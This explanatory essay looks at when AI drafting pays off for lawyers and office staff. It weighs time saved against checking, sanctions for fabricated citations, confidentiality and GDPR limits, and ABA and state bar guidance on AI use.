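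Courts often fine lawyers a few thousand dollars for AI citation errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. The lawyers had cited at least six nonexistent decisions and, when challenged, submitted copies of them that ChatGPT had also made up. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge recently found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

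Some sanctions are much heavier, and a client can lose a case because of her lawyer's mistake. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

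But most cases seem to end with no fine or a small one. American courts imposed a little over $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to American Legal Blogger. About two thirds of the cases in the database are American, according to figures for October from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. If that share also held for the first quarter, penalties averaged about $470 per American case.

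### When AI drafting pays

A writer who uses AI saves drafting time but has to check text she didn't write, and some errors will still get through. Her total cost without AI is the time she spends writing plus the expected cost of her own errors. With AI, it is the time she spends prompting and checking plus the expected cost of the errors she misses. AI drafting therefore pays only if:

*drafting time saved > checking time + additional chance of a missed error × cost of the error*

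Drafting time saved here is the saving before any checking.

The table applies the rule to an internal memo and a court filing. All the inputs are invented, and writers' errors without AI are set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Minutes per document | Internal memo | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 20 | 240 |
| Checking time | 5 | 120 |
| Chance that an error gets through | 2% | 2% |
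| Cost of such an error to the firm | 60 | 3,000 |
| Expected cost of errors | 1.2 | 60 |
| Net gain with checking | 13.8 | 60 |
| Net gain without checking | 14 | −1,685 |

One memo draft in ten contains an error, and checking catches 80% of these errors. The filing takes ten hours by hand, and AI reduces this by 40%, which is within the range that Schwarcz and colleagues found for legal tasks. The lawyer spends six minutes checking each of the filing's 20 citations, opening the decision and confirming that it supports the argument. Each citation has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Checking catches 98% of the wrong citations. The firm loses 50 hours on average to an error that gets through, including correcting the filing, answering the judge and perhaps paying the other side's costs.

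Checking barely changes the net gain on the memo, so a quick look at the most important facts is probably enough. On the filing, the firm would lose 28 hours on average without checking, while a lawyer who checks still keeps one of the four hours she saved.

The result depends on whose losses the lawyer counts. Suppose she cares only about the fine, and every filing with a wrong citation leads to an average penalty of $470. At $300 an hour, that equals 94 minutes of her time. With a 64% chance of a wrong citation, the expected penalty equals about 60 minutes. Checking takes 120 minutes, so she would save time by skipping it, but her client, the other side and the judge would bear the remaining losses. Professional rules that require checking protect these people when a lawyer would benefit from skipping it.

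### Better models and less checking

Better models reduce the chance of an error more than they reduce drafting or checking time. They can save more drafting time, but a lawyer still has to decide what to argue. Checking gets faster if the tool links each claim to the exact passage that supports it, but someone still has to read the passage. Better models don't reduce the harm from an error that gets through, and that harm could grow if the remaining errors take longer to discover.

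If a better model got 0.5% of citations wrong instead of 5%, the net gain on the filing would rise from 60 minutes to 114. But one filing in ten would still contain a wrong citation, so skipping the check would lose the firm 46 minutes on average. With the other numbers unchanged, checking is worthwhile until fewer than about one citation in 500 is wrong.

Legal research tools that look up sources before answering were still far from that level when Magesh and colleagues tested them for a 2025 article. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17–33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These rates are for whole answers from older products, so they can't be compared directly with an error rate per citation.

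People may also check less when they see fewer errors. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the lawyer responds by halving her checking time, she might miss 6% of the wrong citations instead of 2%. The share of filings with an error would then rise from 2% to 3%. Her net gain would still rise from 60 minutes to about 91, so she would have little reason to notice a problem.

There is good evidence that people check too little. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yian Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. In the British government's Copilot diaries from late 2024, people reported spending less time on quality assurance in about half of the entries on emails and meeting summaries. Neither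 study varied the error rate, so they don't show that better models make people check less.

The court figures suggest that better models have so far more than offset any decline in checking, at least for invented cases. Errors in describing real cases are harder to spot and may be replacing some of the invented cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

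### Client and personnel data in the prompt

Some writing requires information that the writer isn't allowed to give to an AI tool. Wan and colleagues had a language model sort their simulated workers' explanations of why a chatbot would save less than 25% of the time on a task. Physical work was the most common reason, but privacy and proprietary systems (a firm's own closed software and databases) accounted for a substantial share. They concluded that these two are the main obstacles to further time savings, apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as the inability to do physical work.

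This is weaker evidence than a survey of employers because a model generated and classified the explanations. The study also covered only a chatbot without access to the firm's systems, and many office assistants can now search an employer's files. Closed systems are therefore probably a smaller obstacle in firms with such an assistant, while the privacy obstacle depends more on law and contracts.

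Restrictions on confidential information can reduce the time that a chatbot saves. Suppose a human resources officer is writing to an employee about returning from long-term sick leave. She needs the employee's medical restrictions, absence dates and earlier agreements, which are in a personnel system that a public chatbot can't open. Writing the letter without AI takes her 30 minutes. With an approved assistant that can read the file, it takes 12 minutes, including checking. If she may use only a public chatbot, she has to describe the case without personal details, get a generic letter and add the facts herself, which takes 24 minutes. The privacy rule therefore reduces her saving from 18 minutes to 6.

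Removing a person's name may not be enough to conceal their identity. In a firm with 40 employees, the description "an accountant who has been on sick leave since March" can identify one person.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use only the data necessary for its purpose. Health data have extra protection. If an outside company processes the data on the employer's behalf, a contract must limit what that company may do with them. An employee who pastes a sick-leave file into her private chatbot account bypasses that contract.

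Professional secrecy covers more than personal data. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality, for example, protects a company's plan to buy a competitor even if the prompt names no individual.

A ban on AI tools doesn't guarantee that staff keep such information out of them. In the Danish survey, 41% of workers whose employers had taken no initiative on chatbots had used one at work. The survey doesn't show how many of them entered confidential data, but an employer can hardly control what staff type into private accounts. An approved tool gives staff less reason to use those accounts for work.

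A firm can avoid much of the risk of outside access by hosting the tool itself or using a supplier that contractually agrees not to keep prompts or train models on them. It still needs to limit what each employee can see through the tool. If the assistant can search every folder, a junior employee's harmless question could bring up a colleague's salary. Secure hosting also doesn't make the output accurate. The AI tool that Deloitte had permission to use ran on a system that the department licensed and hosted. This protected the department's data but could not ensure that anyone looked up the references.

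### What lawyers' rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how existing professional rules for lawyers apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules, but later guidance largely follows it.

The opinion's standard of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do, but not to become technical experts. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, so brainstorming questions for a witness needs less checking than drafting a brief. The lawyer remains responsible for the result either way.

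The confidentiality rule is strictest for "self-learning" tools, which may use what one person enters to improve answers for others. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool. She has to explain the risks and how others might end up with the information, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she works. If she spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool, she may bill those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not the hours the draft would have taken without the tool. She generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool that she will also use for other clients. A flat fee may also be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster.

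In the invented court filing, AI reduces the lawyer's own work from ten hours to eight, including checking. At $300 an hour, the client pays $600 less, and the firm loses that income unless the lawyer has other work to bill. The firm also bears most of the expected cost of errors. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* supports much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. Under the fee rule, a firm paid by the hour has little financial reason to save time, even when its clients would benefit. Fixed prices that reflect the faster work seem a better solution than charging for hours nobody worked, which would be dishonest.

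State guidance from 2026 mostly keeps these principles and makes them more specific. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 tells lawyers to find out whether a supplier keeps prompts, trains models on them or lets others see them. In October, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has separate guidelines on verification, confidentiality, fees and AI agents. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the document tells lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or spent learning a new AI tool.

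New York's courts have gone further on accuracy. Since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court filing there certifies that it contains no fabricated cases or other fictitious AI material, according to Legal AI Governance, a website on these rules. The court rule doesn't require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, though some judges do. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) describes an October guide under which lawyers must verify every citation and keep a record that they did so. If recording each check takes 30 seconds, this adds ten minutes to a filing with 20 citations, a sixth of the net gain in the example.

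The newest proposal concerns AI agents, which can act on their own as well as draft text. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that, under a proposed Florida Bar opinion, agents should never take depositions (sworn testimony before a trial), negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. If Florida adopts the opinion, lawyers there will have to do this work themselves, however good the agents become.

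### What a firm can pay for once

Some of these duties take time on every document, while others mainly need an investment at the start.

| Duty | When it takes time |
|---|---|
| Checking facts, quotations and citations | Every document |
| Deciding which personal details the text needs | Every document that uses them |
| Getting a client's informed consent, where needed | Once per client or case |
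| Vetting a supplier and agreeing a contract | Once, with periodic reviews |
| Setting access rights and training staff | Mostly once, with updates |

Most of the work of protecting confidential information doesn't depend on how much employees use the assistant. Suppose a company spends 200 hours vetting an assistant, negotiating the contract and setting access rights. The approved tool saves the human resources officer 12 minutes more per letter than the public chatbot, so the company makes up the 200 hours after 1,000 similar letters. If 50 employees each write one a week, that takes 20 weeks. A small office that writes 100 such letters a year would need ten years, so it would do better to buy a product that others have already vetted, if it can find one.

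Checking time depends mostly on the number of documents. A firm that produces 1,000 court filings a year and checks each one for two hours spends 2,000 hours on checking, and the next 1,000 filings will take as long. Investment can reduce the time per filing somewhat. Charlotin has built an automated checker that detects hallucinated references. If such a tool finds the case and so saves one of the six minutes spent on each citation, the lawyer saves 20 minutes on a filing, but she still has to read each decision to find out whether it supports her argument.
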